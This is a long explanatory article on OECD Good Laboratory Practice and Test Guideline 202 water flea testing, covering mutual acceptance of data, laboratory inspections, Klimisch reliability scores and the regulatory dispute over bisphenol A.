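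Since Φ(0) is one half, the EC50 is the concentration at which a + b log₁₀ C equals zero:

EC50 = 10^(−a/b) = 10^(2.64/3.83) ≈ 4.9 mg/l

The 95% confidence interval is roughly 4 to 6 mg/l. When the data do not suit a standard method, for example because no concentration has a partial effect, the guideline accepts an approximation, the geometric mean of the highest concentration that immobilises no animals and the lowest that immobilises all. In this study, that would be √(1 × 16), or 4 mg/l, which is close to the fitted value but uses only two of the five counts.

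GLP also applies to the software used for the calculation. Some Test Guidelines refer to free programs that outside developers wrote for the purpose. The OECD says in its GLP FAQ that it has not reviewed or approved these programs. A laboratory that uses one must have evidence that it works for the laboratory's own needs, even if the guideline names it. For a simple spreadsheet, it may be enough to check the functions against a written list of what the laboratory needs them to do.

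The same document gives another case in which GLP requires more than a guideline does. Some guidelines do not ask the laboratory to determine whether a chemical is evenly mixed and stable in the liquid that carries it. A laboratory that skips this step has followed such a guideline but cannot claim full GLP compliance. The Study Director must report the deviation from GLP and assess its effect on the study.

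### The report and the archive

The final report must include the items on two lists. The guideline's list is specific to this experiment and includes the source of the animals, the quality of the water, the number immobilised at each observation, the EC50 with its confidence interval, and graphs of the fitted curve. The GLP list could apply to any study and includes names and addresses, dates, a description of the methods, the results, and where the laboratory stores its records. Both lists include the identity and purity of the chemical, and the GLP list repeats the requirement to name the guideline.

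Quality assurance staff compare the report with the raw data and add a signed statement that lists their inspections and confirms that the report reflects the data. The Study Director signs the report on 14 April, completing the study and accepting responsibility for the validity of the data. The Study Director must also state how far the study complied with GLP. OECD's *Guidance Document for Receiving Authorities on the Review of the GLP Status* (2019) warns regulators about weaker claims, such as that a laboratory worked "in the spirit of GLP".

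After that date, nobody may change the report without recording the change. If the regulator asks for more detail about the method and the answer adds substantially to the report, the Study Director issues a formal amendment. Under guidance the OECD posted in August 2026, the amendment should contain the original passage and the new one, with fresh statements from the Study Director and quality assurance.

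The plan, the raw data and the report then go into the archive. The laboratory also keeps its records of inspections, staff training and calibration, and its superseded operating procedures. Only authorised people may enter the archive, and someone must record whatever goes in or out. If the laboratory closes and has no legal successor, the archive passes to the sponsors. The Principles do not set a retention period, because that depends on national law and the type of product.

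The instructions in Test Guideline 202 end with the report, so a laboratory could throw away its count sheets the next day without violating the guideline.

The table shows which rule settles each main question in the study. "Plan" means that the Study Director decides, within any limits the guideline sets.

| Question | Answer in this study | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Does the manufacturer need data on aquatic invertebrates? | Yes | Data requirement |
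| How many animals are needed at each concentration? | At least 20 | Test Guideline 202 |
| How far apart may the concentrations be? | Preferably a factor of 2.2 at most | Test Guideline 202 |
| Which concentrations will the laboratory use? | 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 mg/l | Plan, as amended |
| How long does the exposure last? | 48 hours | Test Guideline 202 |
| How many controls may be immobile? | 10%, or two of 20 | Test Guideline 202 |
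| How does a technician transfer the animals? | By the laboratory's written method | Standard operating procedure, which GLP requires |
| Who is responsible for the study? | The Study Director | GLP Principles, clause 1.2 |
| Who checks the work from inside the laboratory? | Quality assurance staff outside the study | GLP Principles, part 2 |
| How does a technician correct a count? | The old entry stays legible, with a reason, date and initials | GLP Principles, clause 8.3 |
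| What happens after the loss of a sample? | The Study Director records and assesses a deviation | GLP Principles, clauses 1.2 and 8.1 |
| How does the laboratory calculate the EC50? | Probit analysis | Plan, from the methods that the guideline allows |
| What does the laboratory keep? | The plan, raw data, report and supporting records | GLP Principles, part 10 |
| How long does it keep them? | For the period that the regulator sets | National law |
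| Is an EC50 of 4.9 mg/l a reason to restrict the solvent? | Open | Receiving authority |

### Too many immobile controls

Suppose everything happens as before, except that three of the 20 control animals are immobile after 48 hours. The technician records all three correctly, quality assurance confirms the number, and the Study Director reports it. The Study Director can truthfully state that the study complied with GLP, but it is invalid under Test Guideline 202, because 15% of the controls are immobile and the limit is 10%.

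The laboratory could not rescue the result with arithmetic. Toxicologists sometimes correct for losses among the controls with Abbott's formula, which the same EU regulation uses in a test on fish eggs. If C is the percentage of controls that remain unaffected and P′ is the percentage unaffected at a given concentration, the corrected effect is:

100 × (C − P′) / C

At 2 mg/l, two of the 20 animals were immobile, so P′ is 90, while C is now 85. The formula gives about −6%, as if the solvent had kept the animals healthy. Something else was probably wrong with the animals or the water, and no formula can determine how much it affected each vessel.

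The GLP Principles do require animals to be free of any disease that might interfere with the study when the experiment starts. If the stock was visibly ill on 10 March, the laboratory has broken that rule too. But the animals may have looked healthy, or the laboratory may never find the cause, and the Principles set no limit on how many controls may fail. No single limit would suit every test. In the EU regulation's test on fish eggs, for example, at least 80% of zebrafish controls must hatch, but for rainbow trout the minimum is 66%.

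Applying the guideline reveals this failure only if the laboratory has recorded the third animal. A technician who left it out would bring the recorded figure for the controls down to 10% and make the test appear valid. The rules on raw data exist partly to prevent this. A regulator reading the report has to apply the guideline separately, because the OECD's 2019 guidance on reviewing GLP status does not cover the scientific evaluation of a study.

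A laboratory in this position will want to run the test again and might prefer not to disclose the first attempt. The guideline has no rule about abandoned studies. Under GLP, according to the OECD, a laboratory that terminates a study early must explain why in an amendment to the plan and update the master schedule. The failed attempt therefore stays on record even if the sponsor submits only the second study. Without this record, a laboratory could repeat a test until it got a convenient answer and report only that one.

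### Lost raw data

In the second case, the experiment goes as it did originally. One control is immobile, the oxygen level is high and the EC50 is 4.9 mg/l. The Study Director signs the report. A year later, a flood destroys the count sheets and the computer files, and the laboratory has no copies.

The report still contains everything that Test Guideline 202 requires. An expert could recalculate the EC50 from the table and get the same value, which may well be correct. But the laboratory has failed to comply with GLP, which requires it to store raw data securely for the period that the regulator sets.

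The loss matters because nobody can now carry out a study audit. The EU definition, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, describes a study audit as a comparison of the raw data and associated records with the report, to determine whether the laboratory reported the data accurately and followed its plan and procedures. Without the sheets, an auditor cannot tell an honest table from an invented one. Government inspectors faced the same problem at Industrial Bio-Test. The Principles also exempt short-term studies from the duty to retain a sample, so the laboratory can analyse leftover solvent to check the batch only if it chose to keep some.

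If the laboratory loses the sheets before it finishes the report, quality assurance cannot confirm that the report reflects the raw data, and the regulator will see that the quality assurance statement is missing. If the laboratory loses them afterwards, the report already contains a complete and truthful statement, so somebody has to visit the archive or ask for the records to discover the violation.

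The regulator may then reject a correct result. The OECD's 2019 guidance says only that a regulator "may consider" rejecting data if it cannot accept the claim of GLP compliance, so the decision is a matter of judgement. The manufacturer might have to pay for a second test that gives the same EC50. This drawback of the conduct rules affects honest laboratories as well as dishonest ones, because a regulator would need the missing records to tell them apart.

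### The wrong endpoint

In the third case, a different solvent does not immobilise water fleas within two days but does stop them reproducing. The manufacturer orders a test under Test Guideline 202. The laboratory expects low toxicity, so it runs what the guideline calls a limit test, with 20 animals at 100 mg/l and 20 controls. After 48 hours, all 40 are swimming.

The result is almost certain. If 100 mg/l immobilised half of all water fleas, the chance that all 20 in the test would keep swimming would be (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. The laboratory therefore reports an EC50 above 100 mg/l. The controls and the oxygen level meet the criteria, the records are complete, and quality assurance finds no faults.

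Yet the study gives no information about the harm that this solvent causes. The animals were less than a day old at the start, and the test ended long before they could have offspring. To detect the effect, a laboratory would need a different method, such as OECD's *Test No. 211*, which exposes young females for 21 days and counts their living offspring. The juvenile hormone screen that the European Commission recognised in December 2025 also uses *Daphnia magna*, but again for a different endpoint.

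Neither Test Guideline 202 nor the GLP Principles can catch this failure. The guideline takes the endpoint as given and explains how to measure it. The GLP Principles require the plan to state the study's purpose, and this plan truthfully gives it as measuring short-term immobilisation. Quality assurance staff can confirm that the statement is there, but no GLP rule allows them to object that the manufacturer should have asked a different question.

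The failure can be caught only through the data requirements or by the receiving authority. If the law also requires a long-term test, the authority can see that the manufacturer's file is incomplete. If it does not, the authority has to recognise from other evidence, such as the solvent's chemical structure or data on a similar substance, that the solvent might harm reproduction. Under mutual acceptance of data, the authority could still request the 21-day test. The OECD wrote in its 2015 questions and answers that governments "can always require more tests" if they need additional information for a decision.

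This safeguard is less dependable than the other two. An inspector can check an immobile control or an empty archive against a written rule. But a solvent's effect on reproduction may be unknown until someone tests for it, and the law does not always require that test. Under REACH, a company that makes or imports too little of the solvent to fall under Annex IX could meet the standard requirement for testing on invertebrates with the flawless 48-hour study.

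## 1989 to 2023: inspection, mutual acceptance and the studies left outside

A Canadian regulator that receives a water flea study from an Italian laboratory sees only the report. The raw data are archived abroad, and another government oversees the laboratory. The regulator can check the report against Test Guideline 202, but someone has to visit the laboratory to find out whether it followed the GLP Principles. The promise OECD countries made in 1981 to accept one another's data therefore depends on whether they trust one another's inspectors.

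### The Council act of 1989

The OECD Council recommended some common features for national monitoring in 1983. Two years later, officials from 17 countries began working out the practical details, according to OECD's *Revised Guides for Compliance Monitoring Procedures for Good Laboratory Practice* (1995). On 2 October 1989, the Council replaced the recommendation with a partly binding act.

Under the act, a country whose laboratories test chemicals under GLP must set up a monitoring procedure based on inspections and study audits, and name an authority to run it. It must also require laboratory managers to declare, where applicable, that a study complied with GLP. Other members must then recognise that country's assurance about its laboratories' data. They can ask the country about a particular laboratory or study if they have good reason.

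Canada's Pest Management Regulatory Agency, in *Good Laboratory Practice* (1998), reads the act as limiting the 1981 promise to data from countries with monitoring authorities. This gives governments a commercial reason to inspect domestic laboratories, because companies in a country without inspections may have to repeat their studies elsewhere.

### Inspections and study audits

Inspectors examine how a laboratory is managed, interview its key technical staff and assess the quality of its data. They also audit one or more studies by tracing the figures in a report back to the raw data. The OECD guides call for inspectors to have scientific training and no financial interest in the laboratory or its sponsors. Because inspectors see commercial secrets, the guides restrict who may read their reports.

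If the inspectors find only minor faults, the laboratory has to correct them. If the faults are serious, the monitoring authority can publish a statement of what was wrong, recommend that a regulator reject a study, remove the laboratory from the programme or, in some countries, go to court. The laboratory should have a way to contest the findings.

In Canada, the Standards Council of Canada inspects laboratories for a fee, typically every two years, while the Pest Management Regulatory Agency reviews the studies. The agency emphasises that the inspectors do not assess whether a study had a suitable design, objective or test system, or whether its results were interpreted correctly.

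Most national programmes inspect each laboratory every two to three years, according to the OECD's 2019 guidance for regulators, but some inspect only when a regulator receives data. Monitoring authorities report the results each year, and regulators can look them up on a password-protected website. Each laboratory's entry gives its address, inspection date, compliance status and the types of test covered. If the status is "not in compliance", regulators should reject GLP claims for any study completed since the last successful inspection. An inspection may not cover every type of test a laboratory does, so a laboratory may have passed for toxicity tests in mammals but never have been inspected for tests on water fleas.

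Inspectors audit only a sample of studies, so a regulator usually relies on evidence about how the laboratory generally conducts its studies. If a report contains inconsistent results or an implausible explanation, the regulator can request an audit of that study. For a foreign laboratory, the request goes through the regulator's own monitoring authority to its counterpart abroad. A fabricated study with consistent, plausible results would be less likely to prompt a request, which is one reason to audit some studies at random.

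### Checking the inspectors

National programmes can be lax too, so the OECD arranges for countries to evaluate one another's programmes, normally every ten years. Two or three inspectors from other countries review the programme's documents and then watch its staff carry out a full inspection, including the study audits. A working group of all the participating programmes discusses the inspectors' report. Teams made seven such visits in 2022, including to the programmes of South Korea, Norway, India and the US EPA, according to the OECD's *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring* (2023). A country can have several programmes because different agencies regulate medicines, pesticides and industrial chemicals.

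Other countries have to accept an OECD member's data from studies completed on or after the date when the working group concludes that the member's programme complies with the 1989 act. They can choose whether to accept earlier studies, even if the laboratory worked in exactly the same way.

Some OECD members, including Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania and Luxembourg, have no programme that has passed, according to OECD's undated list, *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes which participate in the Mutual Acceptance Data*. These members must accept qualifying data from other countries, but other countries need not accept theirs.

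The evaluation is a fairly light check. A team observes one inspection, the programme knows the team is watching, and if standards slipped the following year, almost a decade could pass before the next visit. But the evaluators are working inspectors who can recognise a superficial audit, and their own regulators will have to rely on the programme they approve.

### Countries outside the OECD

In November 1997, the Council opened the system to non-members. A government that wants to join first becomes a provisional adherent, which means it agrees to accept qualifying data from existing participants, though they do not yet have to accept its data. It then builds an inspection programme, with technical help, and sends observers to evaluations of other programmes. If its own programme passes an evaluation, the government can become a full adherent with the same rights and duties as a member.

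Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore and South Africa had completed the process by November 2015. Thailand has since joined, according to the OECD's *International Regulatory Co‑operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*. Argentina's membership covers only industrial chemicals, pesticides and biocides (products such as disinfectants and wood preservatives).

Some monitoring authorities inspect laboratories in countries that do not participate in the system, but the OECD says other governments do not have to accept the resulting studies. The system relies on a national authority that has jurisdiction over the laboratory and can return to inspect it again, which a visiting foreign inspector may not be able to do.

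### What a government has to accept

A government that receives a qualifying study must accept it for assessment and may not ask for the same study again. The OECD's slogan is "tested once, accepted for assessment everywhere". Because the commitment covers only acceptance for assessment, the government can still interpret the results differently from the country where the laboratory is, require tests on other endpoints, or refuse to let the product onto its market.

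If an inspected laboratory in Italy properly ran a 48-hour water flea test on a solvent, Canada could not demand that a Canadian laboratory repeat it. Canada could still decide that the result is of little use in judging the solvent's risk in Canadian lakes, or ask for the 21-day reproduction test.

The boundary between a repeat and a further test is not always clear. The OECD lets governments require more tests when results conflict, for example, and a regulator that distrusted a study could try to present a repeat as a request for more information. Companies can report a rejected study to the OECD Secretariat. The Decision binds governments, but the OECD mainly relies on peer pressure to make them comply.

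Acceptance also depends on the receiving authority agreeing that the study meets the conditions. The authority can reject a study with too many immobile controls because it fails the Test Guideline, or one with an incomplete quality assurance statement because its GLP status is in doubt. Neither rejection would break the promise of mutual acceptance.

### The estimated savings

In 2019, the OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* estimated that the organisation's chemicals programme saved governments and industry about €309 million a year. The estimate covers the whole programme, including standard formats for pesticide applications and software that predicts toxicity from a chemical's structure. The background note to the 1981 Decision attributes the whole amount to mutual acceptance. This is only a slight overstatement, because avoided repeat tests account for nearly all of the savings.

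Pesticides contribute the most. The OECD assumed that companies introduce 11 new pesticides a year, spend €21.5 million testing each one, and sell it in an average of 3.5 regions of the world. Without mutual acceptance, it estimated, a company would have to repeat 35% of the testing for each of the other 2.5 regions:

2.5 × 0.35 × 11 × €21.5 million ≈ €207 million a year

Similar calculations gave about €61 million for biocides and €45 million for new industrial chemicals. The programme costs about €8 million a year to run.

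The 35% comes from a survey that asked companies to imagine a world without the system. If the true share were half that, the saving on pesticides would also halve, to about €103 million. The OECD considers 35% conservative because it implies that governments would still accept 65% of data produced by unfamiliar methods. Mutual acceptance also spares an estimated 22,800 animals a year for new industrial chemicals alone.

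Most of the savings go to the companies that would have paid for the tests. The OECD says the main aim is to protect health and the environment, and that governments also benefit by sharing the work of assessing chemicals. But a pesticide manufacturer has the most obvious financial reason to want its studies to qualify, which helps explain why laboratories tolerate the cost of GLP.

### ISO/IEC 17025

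Many laboratories that never run a GLP study follow ISO/IEC 17025, a competence standard that EU law also accepts for tests of physical hazards. It grew out of a 1978 guide in which laboratory accreditation bodies defined technical competence, whereas governments created GLP in response to fraud. A typical user is a water company's laboratory that measures lead in hundreds of samples a week by the same method.

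An accreditation body assesses whether the laboratory can perform particular tests and lists those tests in a "scope of accreditation". It returns periodically to check that the laboratory is still competent. It may also require proficiency testing, in which several laboratories analyse the same material and compare their results. Accreditation for measuring lead gives a customer reason to trust the laboratory's next lead result, even though nobody has audited that sample.

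GLP is organised around the individual study. OECD (2016), a position paper on the two systems, explains that a long animal study may involve chemists, pathologists and several sites, and may include assays the laboratory will never use again. Proficiency testing would help little with an assay developed for one chemical. GLP instead requires a plan, a Study Director and enough records to reconstruct what happened.

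ISO/IEC 17025 covers some of what chemical regulation assigns to the Test Guidelines, because an assessor considers whether the laboratory can get the right answer with a given method. It has no equivalent of GLP's Study Director, who is responsible for one study from plan to archive. The OECD concludes that using one system to meet the purposes of the other is impractical and often inappropriate. It makes a partial exception for simple measurements of physical and chemical properties, which a laboratory could perform well under ISO/IEC 17025, although the study may still not satisfy a law that requires GLP. A few national programmes, including Belgium's and Germany's, list detergents as a product for which either system is acceptable.

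### Four combinations

A study can follow a Test Guideline, the GLP Principles, both or neither. The table shows what each combination means for a government in the mutual acceptance system.

| Study | Example | Must the government accept it for assessment? | What the regulator still has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline and GLP | A 48-hour water flea test in an inspected laboratory | Yes, if the country's programme has passed its evaluation | What the result means for safety |
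| GLP only | A new test for hormone effects in the same laboratory | No | Whether the method can detect the hazard |
| Guideline only | A 48-hour water flea test in a university laboratory without a GLP system | No | Whether the records support the result |
| Neither | A university experiment on a newly discovered effect | No | Both the method and the records |

The OECD says that governments may choose to use a study they have no duty to accept if they consider it scientifically valid. Such studies include older ones and those that use methods for which no Test Guideline exists yet. Governments often take a "weight of evidence" approach, considering all the relevant studies together and giving more weight to the better ones.

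A GLP study that uses a new method gives regulators a reliable account of the experiment, but two countries may still disagree about whether the method works. A company that relies on such a study risks one regulator asking for another test. If no Test Guideline covers the hazard, the company may have no alternative to using a new method.

If a study follows a guideline but not GLP, regulators know the method but have weaker evidence that the study was carried out as described. They differ in how readily they accept such studies. The Pest Management Regulatory Agency requires a company to request a waiver and justify the study, and then considers the company's reasons and the study's importance. In the United States, EPA may refuse to treat the study as reliable. The REACH rules are more lenient for older studies. Under Annex XI, a company can use one that followed neither GLP nor a recognised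 method if it covered the main measurements, exposed the animals for long enough and is adequately documented.

Most academic toxicology follows neither set of rules. University researchers usually want to discover an effect or explain how it happens, and repeating a standard test would rarely get them a grant or a publication. They are therefore often the first to report a harm that no guideline covers. But their papers may leave out details that a regulator needs, and nobody has inspected their notebooks.

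A study that fully followed the Test Guidelines and the Principles of Good Laboratory Practice can still lack the right to acceptance if it took place in a country whose monitoring programme has not passed its evaluation, because other governments have not agreed to rely on that country's inspections. A regulator may accept the study anyway or ask its own monitoring authority to investigate.

### Klimisch scores

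Regulators and companies needed a consistent way to rate all these studies. In 1997, Hans-Josef Klimisch and two colleagues at the German chemical company BASF proposed four categories of reliability:

| Score | Category | Typical study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable without restriction | Follows an accepted guideline or closely resembles one, preferably under GLP |
| 2 | Reliable with restrictions | Departs from a guideline or has none, but is well documented and scientifically acceptable |
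| 3 | Not reliable | Has a serious flaw in its method, or documentation too poor to convince an expert |
| 4 | Not assignable | Available only as an abstract or a second-hand account with too little detail |

The scores came into wide use, and companies still enter them in their REACH registration files. Regulators generally look for a study with a score of 1 or 2 to reach a conclusion on an endpoint, and use studies with other scores as supporting evidence at most.

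The four scores do not exactly match the four combinations. The word "preferably" means that a guideline study can score 1 without GLP, and an academic experiment that follows neither set of rules can score 2 if its authors describe it well enough. A reviewer can quickly give a 1 to a study that declares compliance with both the guideline and GLP, but needs a longer argument to score an academic paper. Critics say this favours industry, which pays for most GLP studies.

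Klimisch and his colleagues treated reliability separately from relevance, which is whether a study is appropriate for the hazard in question. The 48-hour test of the solvent that harms reproduction would score 1 but be useless as evidence about reproduction. A reviewer who sorts studies by score before checking what they measured could keep that test and discard a university paper that had found the harm.

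### Bisphenol A and the quarrel over GLP

Regulators faced this problem with bisphenol A (BPA), an industrial chemical that is used in hard plastics and food can linings and weakly imitates the hormone oestrogen. By 2008, academic researchers had published hundreds of animal studies, many of which reported effects at doses far below those regulators considered safe. The FDA and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) nevertheless relied mainly on two large industry-funded studies, conducted under GLP, that had found no such effects.

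Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008) argued in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* that the agencies had mistaken GLP compliance for good science. In their view, a finding becomes credible when independent laboratories reproduce it with the most sensitive methods available, and GLP requires neither replication nor those methods. The article appeared in print in 2009, and the debate continued in the same journal into 2010.

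Becker, Janus and colleagues (2009), five employees of trade associations including the American Chemistry Council, defended the rules in *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments*. They called GLP requirements "indispensable" for confidence in safety studies and stressed that raw laboratory records should be open to independent review. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009) replied in *Good Laboratory Practices* that they did not object to the original purpose of GLP, which was to make fraud less likely in contract laboratories by setting standards for record-keeping.

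The trade associations also softened, or at least clarified, their position. Becker, Janus and colleagues (2010), in *Good Laboratory Practices*, denied that they wanted to exclude academic studies in advance and said that reviewers should evaluate and weigh every study, whether or not it followed GLP. By then, both sides accepted that GLP was useful for record-keeping and that compliance alone did not settle a scientific question. They still disagreed about how much weight to give a large GLP study relative to many smaller academic ones.

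Rochelle Tyl, the study director of the industry-funded studies, complained in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (2009) that the critics had attacked GLP without discussing the separate role of test guidelines. She was defending her own work, but the distinction matters. If GLP studies had missed a real effect because their method was insensitive, the remedy would be a better method, which a laboratory could use under GLP.

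Critics sometimes confused GLP with the validation of test methods. In *Biomonitoring Studies Should Be Used by Regulatory Agencies to Assess Human Exposure* (2010), Laura Vandenberg and colleagues equated validated protocols with GLP studies, and wrote that EFSA and FDA had used only data from these and left nearly 1,000 other studies unused. GLP governs how a study is conducted and does not validate its protocol. If the agencies were using GLP as a substitute for validation, as Vandenberg and colleagues believed, they were relying on it for something the Test Guidelines are meant to provide.

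### A dispute over prostate weights

One of the disagreements shows which questions GLP could help to answer. Frederick vom Saal's group had reported heavier prostates in male mice whose mothers received daily BPA doses of 2 or 20 micrograms per kilogram of body weight during pregnancy. Tyl's mouse study followed GLP and OECD Test Guideline 416, a method for testing reproduction over two generations. Tyl (2010), in *Good Laboratory Practices*, reported no effect on prostate weight at any dose from 3 micrograms to 600 milligrams.

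Vom Saal and Myers (2010) argued in *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices* that Tyl's evidence on the prostate was flawed. According to Tyl, they thought the prostates of her untreated mice were unusually large, probably because of inflammation. If so, the comparison could have missed an increase caused by BPA. This would be the same kind of problem as sick controls in a water flea test, but there was no equivalent of the 10% limit to settle it.

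GLP could help to establish the prostate weights, the ages of the mice and how staff removed the tissue. If the laboratory kept suitable specimens, a pathologist could also look for inflammation. But deciding what a normal mouse prostate weighs requires data from other laboratories and a judgement about which of them are comparable. The experiment by vom Saal's group might have been more sensitive, but a regulator did not have the same assurance about its records.

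Funding made each side more suspicious of the other. Vom Saal and Myers wrote that the chemical industry had paid for all of Tyl's research on BPA, and that no industry-funded study had found an effect at low doses, while more than 200 government-funded animal studies had. This pattern could reflect bias among industry's scientists, their choice of methods, or a preference among academics and journals for positive results, and counting the papers on each side cannot distinguish between these explanations.

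### The CLARITY-BPA experiment

US government agencies tried to do so by having both sides study the same animals. In 2012, the FDA, the National Toxicology Program and the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences began a programme called CLARITY-BPA. FDA scientists ran a core study of rats under GLP, using standard toxicological measurements. Fourteen academic groups received animals or tissues from the same experiment and examined them for effects they specialised in, such as changes in the brain, ovaries and prostate.

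The FDA laboratory gave pregnant rats one of five daily doses of BPA, from 2.5 to 25,000 micrograms per kilogram, and later dosed their pups directly. Some pups received BPA only until weaning, at three weeks, and others for up to two years. Other groups received a synthetic oestrogen, to check whether these rats responded to a known hormone. The academic researchers measured coded samples, so they did not know during their measurements which animals had received BPA.

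In its 2018 report, the core study found few effects that its authors could distinguish from normal variation. One was an increase in mammary tumours among females given the lowest dose until weaning. The higher doses did not produce a similar increase, so the authors doubted that BPA was the cause. Several academic groups reported effects at 2.5 micrograms, some of which were also weaker or absent at higher doses.

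Toxicologists and hormone researchers read this pattern differently. Toxicologists usually expect a real effect to grow with the dose, so they treat an isolated difference at the lowest doses as probably due to chance. With 100 independent comparisons and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about five would look significant even if BPA did nothing. Hormone researchers answer that hormones can have stronger effects at low doses than at high ones, so requiring a steady increase would rule out the effects they study. Critics of the core study also objected to the strain of rat and to dosing by stomach tube, which can cause stress.

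Because the animals came from one experiment, poor records of their doses or identities could not easily explain why the two sets of results differed. The remaining disagreement was about what to measure and how to interpret it, and the GLP Principles cover neither. The programme also showed that a single project can fall under more than one of the four combinations. The rats lived and received their doses under GLP, but academic laboratories then measured effects that no Test Guideline covered.

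### Three intake limits for one chemical

EFSA's own assessments moved from one end of the table of combinations to the other. Its limits are tolerable daily intakes, the amounts that a person could consume every day for life without appreciable risk. In 2015, EFSA set a temporary limit of 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, based on changes in kidney weight in Tyl's two-generation mouse study. The agency estimated that the critical dose in the mice corresponded to 609 micrograms per kilogram in people, and divided it by 150 to allow for uncertainty:

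609 µg ÷ 150 ≈ 4 µg

For its next assessment, published in April 2023, EFSA reviewed more than 800 new publications and did not restrict itself to guideline or GLP studies. It based the new limit on an academic experiment that found more Th17 cells, a type of immune cell involved in inflammation, in the spleens of mice exposed to BPA. EFSA estimated the dose that would increase these cells by 40% and took the lower end of the statistical range, 0.53 micrograms per kilogram a day. It converted this to 8.2 nanograms (billionths of a gram) in people, because the two species process BPA differently, and divided by 50:

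8.2 ng ÷ 50 ≈ 0.16 ng, which EFSA rounded to 0.2 ng

The new limit was 20,000 times lower than the old one. Most consumers in Europe exceeded it, so EFSA concluded that BPA in food was a health concern.

The German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) argued that EFSA had not shown that the change in immune cells would lead to illness, and derived its own limit of 200 nanograms from effects on sperm in rats. That was 1,000 times EFSA's figure but a twentieth of the 2015 limit. The two agencies had access to the same literature and neither had excluded studies for not following GLP, so their dispute was about which effects to count as harm and how to calculate a safe dose.

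A food safety commission of the German Research Foundation later criticised the mouse experiment in more detail, in *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A* (2024). It noted that the five limits regulators had proposed since 2006 differed by a factor of up to 250,000. It objected that too little was known about what an increase in Th17 cells in a mouse's spleen meant for health, how BPA might cause the increase, or whether it also happened in people. The experiment had also not examined how the animals absorbed and eliminated BPA, and the commission complained that the raw data were unavailable.

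GLP could have remedied only the last of these complaints. Had the laboratory worked under GLP, a regulator could have requested an audit and checked the cell counts, but would still not have known whether the cells mattered. A Test Guideline for this endpoint would have had to address that question first, because validation includes showing that a test is relevant to the hazard.

Under mutual acceptance, a government must accept a qualifying study for assessment, but it may decide that another study is more informative, even one that follows neither the Test Guidelines nor Good Laboratory Practice. EFSA therefore did not break the rules by moving away from Tyl's study. In December 2024, the European Commission cited EFSA's assessment when it banned BPA from most materials that touch food.

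## 1997 to 2026: test methods keep changing while the conduct rules stand

The OECD has adopted more than 100 new Test Guidelines since it revised the GLP Principles in 1997, but it has not amended the Principles again. No Test Guideline yet covers the immune cells that EFSA used to set its 2023 limit for bisphenol A, though a country could propose one.

### Counting the changes

The text of the 1981 Decision includes a list of amendments to the Test Guidelines. The entries from September 1998, when the OECD adopted its first batch after the GLP revision, total 90 new guidelines, 78 updates and nine deletions. However, the list omits a batch from October 2017 and ends in September 2019.

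OECD (2023), a fuller list that names each guideline, extends to July 2023. Later figures come from the 2024 and 2025 issues of the newsletter *Les informations de la coordination nationale pour les lignes directrices de l'OCDE*. It is published by Ineris, the French institute for industrial safety and the environment, whose staff represent France in the Test Guidelines programme. The 2026 figures are minimums compiled from several announcements.

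| Published | New guidelines | Updated guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| September 1998 to July 2023 | 113 | 105 |
| June 2024 | 3 | 3 |
| June 2025 | 1 | 26, including minor corrections |
| July 2026 | At least 6 | At least 3 |

The OECD also deleted ten guidelines between 1998 and 2023. One was Test Guideline 401, the old method for finding the dose that kills half of a group of animals. The collection has changed every year since 2006.

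Some guidelines change far more often than others. The OECD last updated Test Guideline 202, the water flea test, in 2004. Test Guideline 442C, a chemical test for skin allergy, first appeared in 2015 and went through five updates and two corrections in the next ten years. A laboratory that specialises in one old method may therefore see as little change in its guideline as in GLP.

Changes to the two texts also need different levels of approval. In April 2018, the OECD Council authorised a committee of chemicals officials to amend the Test Guidelines, citing their "purely technical nature". This authority does not extend to the GLP Principles.

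Frequent changes could undermine mutual acceptance if each one made older studies worthless. The OECD therefore delays the deletion of an old guideline or superseded version by 18 months. After that, new studies that use the old text are no longer guaranteed acceptance, but regulators can still consult it when they assess old reports.

### From proposal to adoption

A university, company or government agency can develop a new method, but a national coordinator usually has to propose it to the OECD. According to OECD's *National co-ordinators of the Test Guidelines programme*, these officials represent the regulatory authorities of countries in the mutual acceptance system. They meet once a year, usually in April, to choose projects and approve guidelines. Industry, environmental and animal welfare groups also contribute.

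Proposers state on a form which regulatory need the method would meet, which chemicals it suits, how far its validation has progressed and whether anyone owns rights to part of it. In April 2025, the coordinators considered 25 proposals and accepted 21. They turned down two British proposals for thyroid tests, partly because nobody had discussed them with the relevant experts first. Germany and the Netherlands questioned a Japanese cancer test for the second year running. The coordinators could not agree on it, so they accepted the project but required a further decision before anyone drafts a guideline.

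The lead country then drafts the guideline with a group of experts, who check the validation evidence. Governments and the public comment on the draft, often more than once, and the coordinators look for consensus on the final text. After the coordinators approve it, the committee adopts the guideline and the OECD publishes it.

An OECD brochure from December 2024 says that this part of the process typically takes one and a half to three years. ICAPO (2026), a coalition of animal protection groups that takes part in the programme, gives a similar range of one to three years. Individual projects vary more widely:

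| Project | Joined the work plan | Published |
|---|---|---|
| ToxTracker, a cell test for genetic damage | April 2025 | July 2026 |
| Fish test for oestrogen-like activity | April 2020 | June 2024 |
| Test for accumulation in a freshwater crustacean | April 2019 | June 2024 |
| Revision of a test on cattle corneas | 2018 | June 2025 |

These times exclude most of the work on the method. Laboratories tried out a contact toxicity test for solitary bees between 2014 and 2016, but the guideline did not appear until June 2025. By contrast, the coordinators accepted and completed six small revisions at a single meeting in 2025.

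### Validation under Guidance Document 34

Before a method can become a guideline, its developers have to show that it is reproducible and relevant. The main instructions are in OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* (2005), usually called Guidance Document 34. Its criteria go back to a 1996 workshop in Solna, Sweden.

The developer first explains the scientific basis of the method and writes a detailed procedure, including controls and rules for interpreting the data. The developer's own laboratory repeats the test over time to check whether the results are stable. Other laboratories then learn the procedure and test a set of coded chemicals, so that staff do not know which results to expect. These ring trials can reveal that the method depends on something the developer does but left out of the written procedure. Finally, independent experts review the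 evidence.

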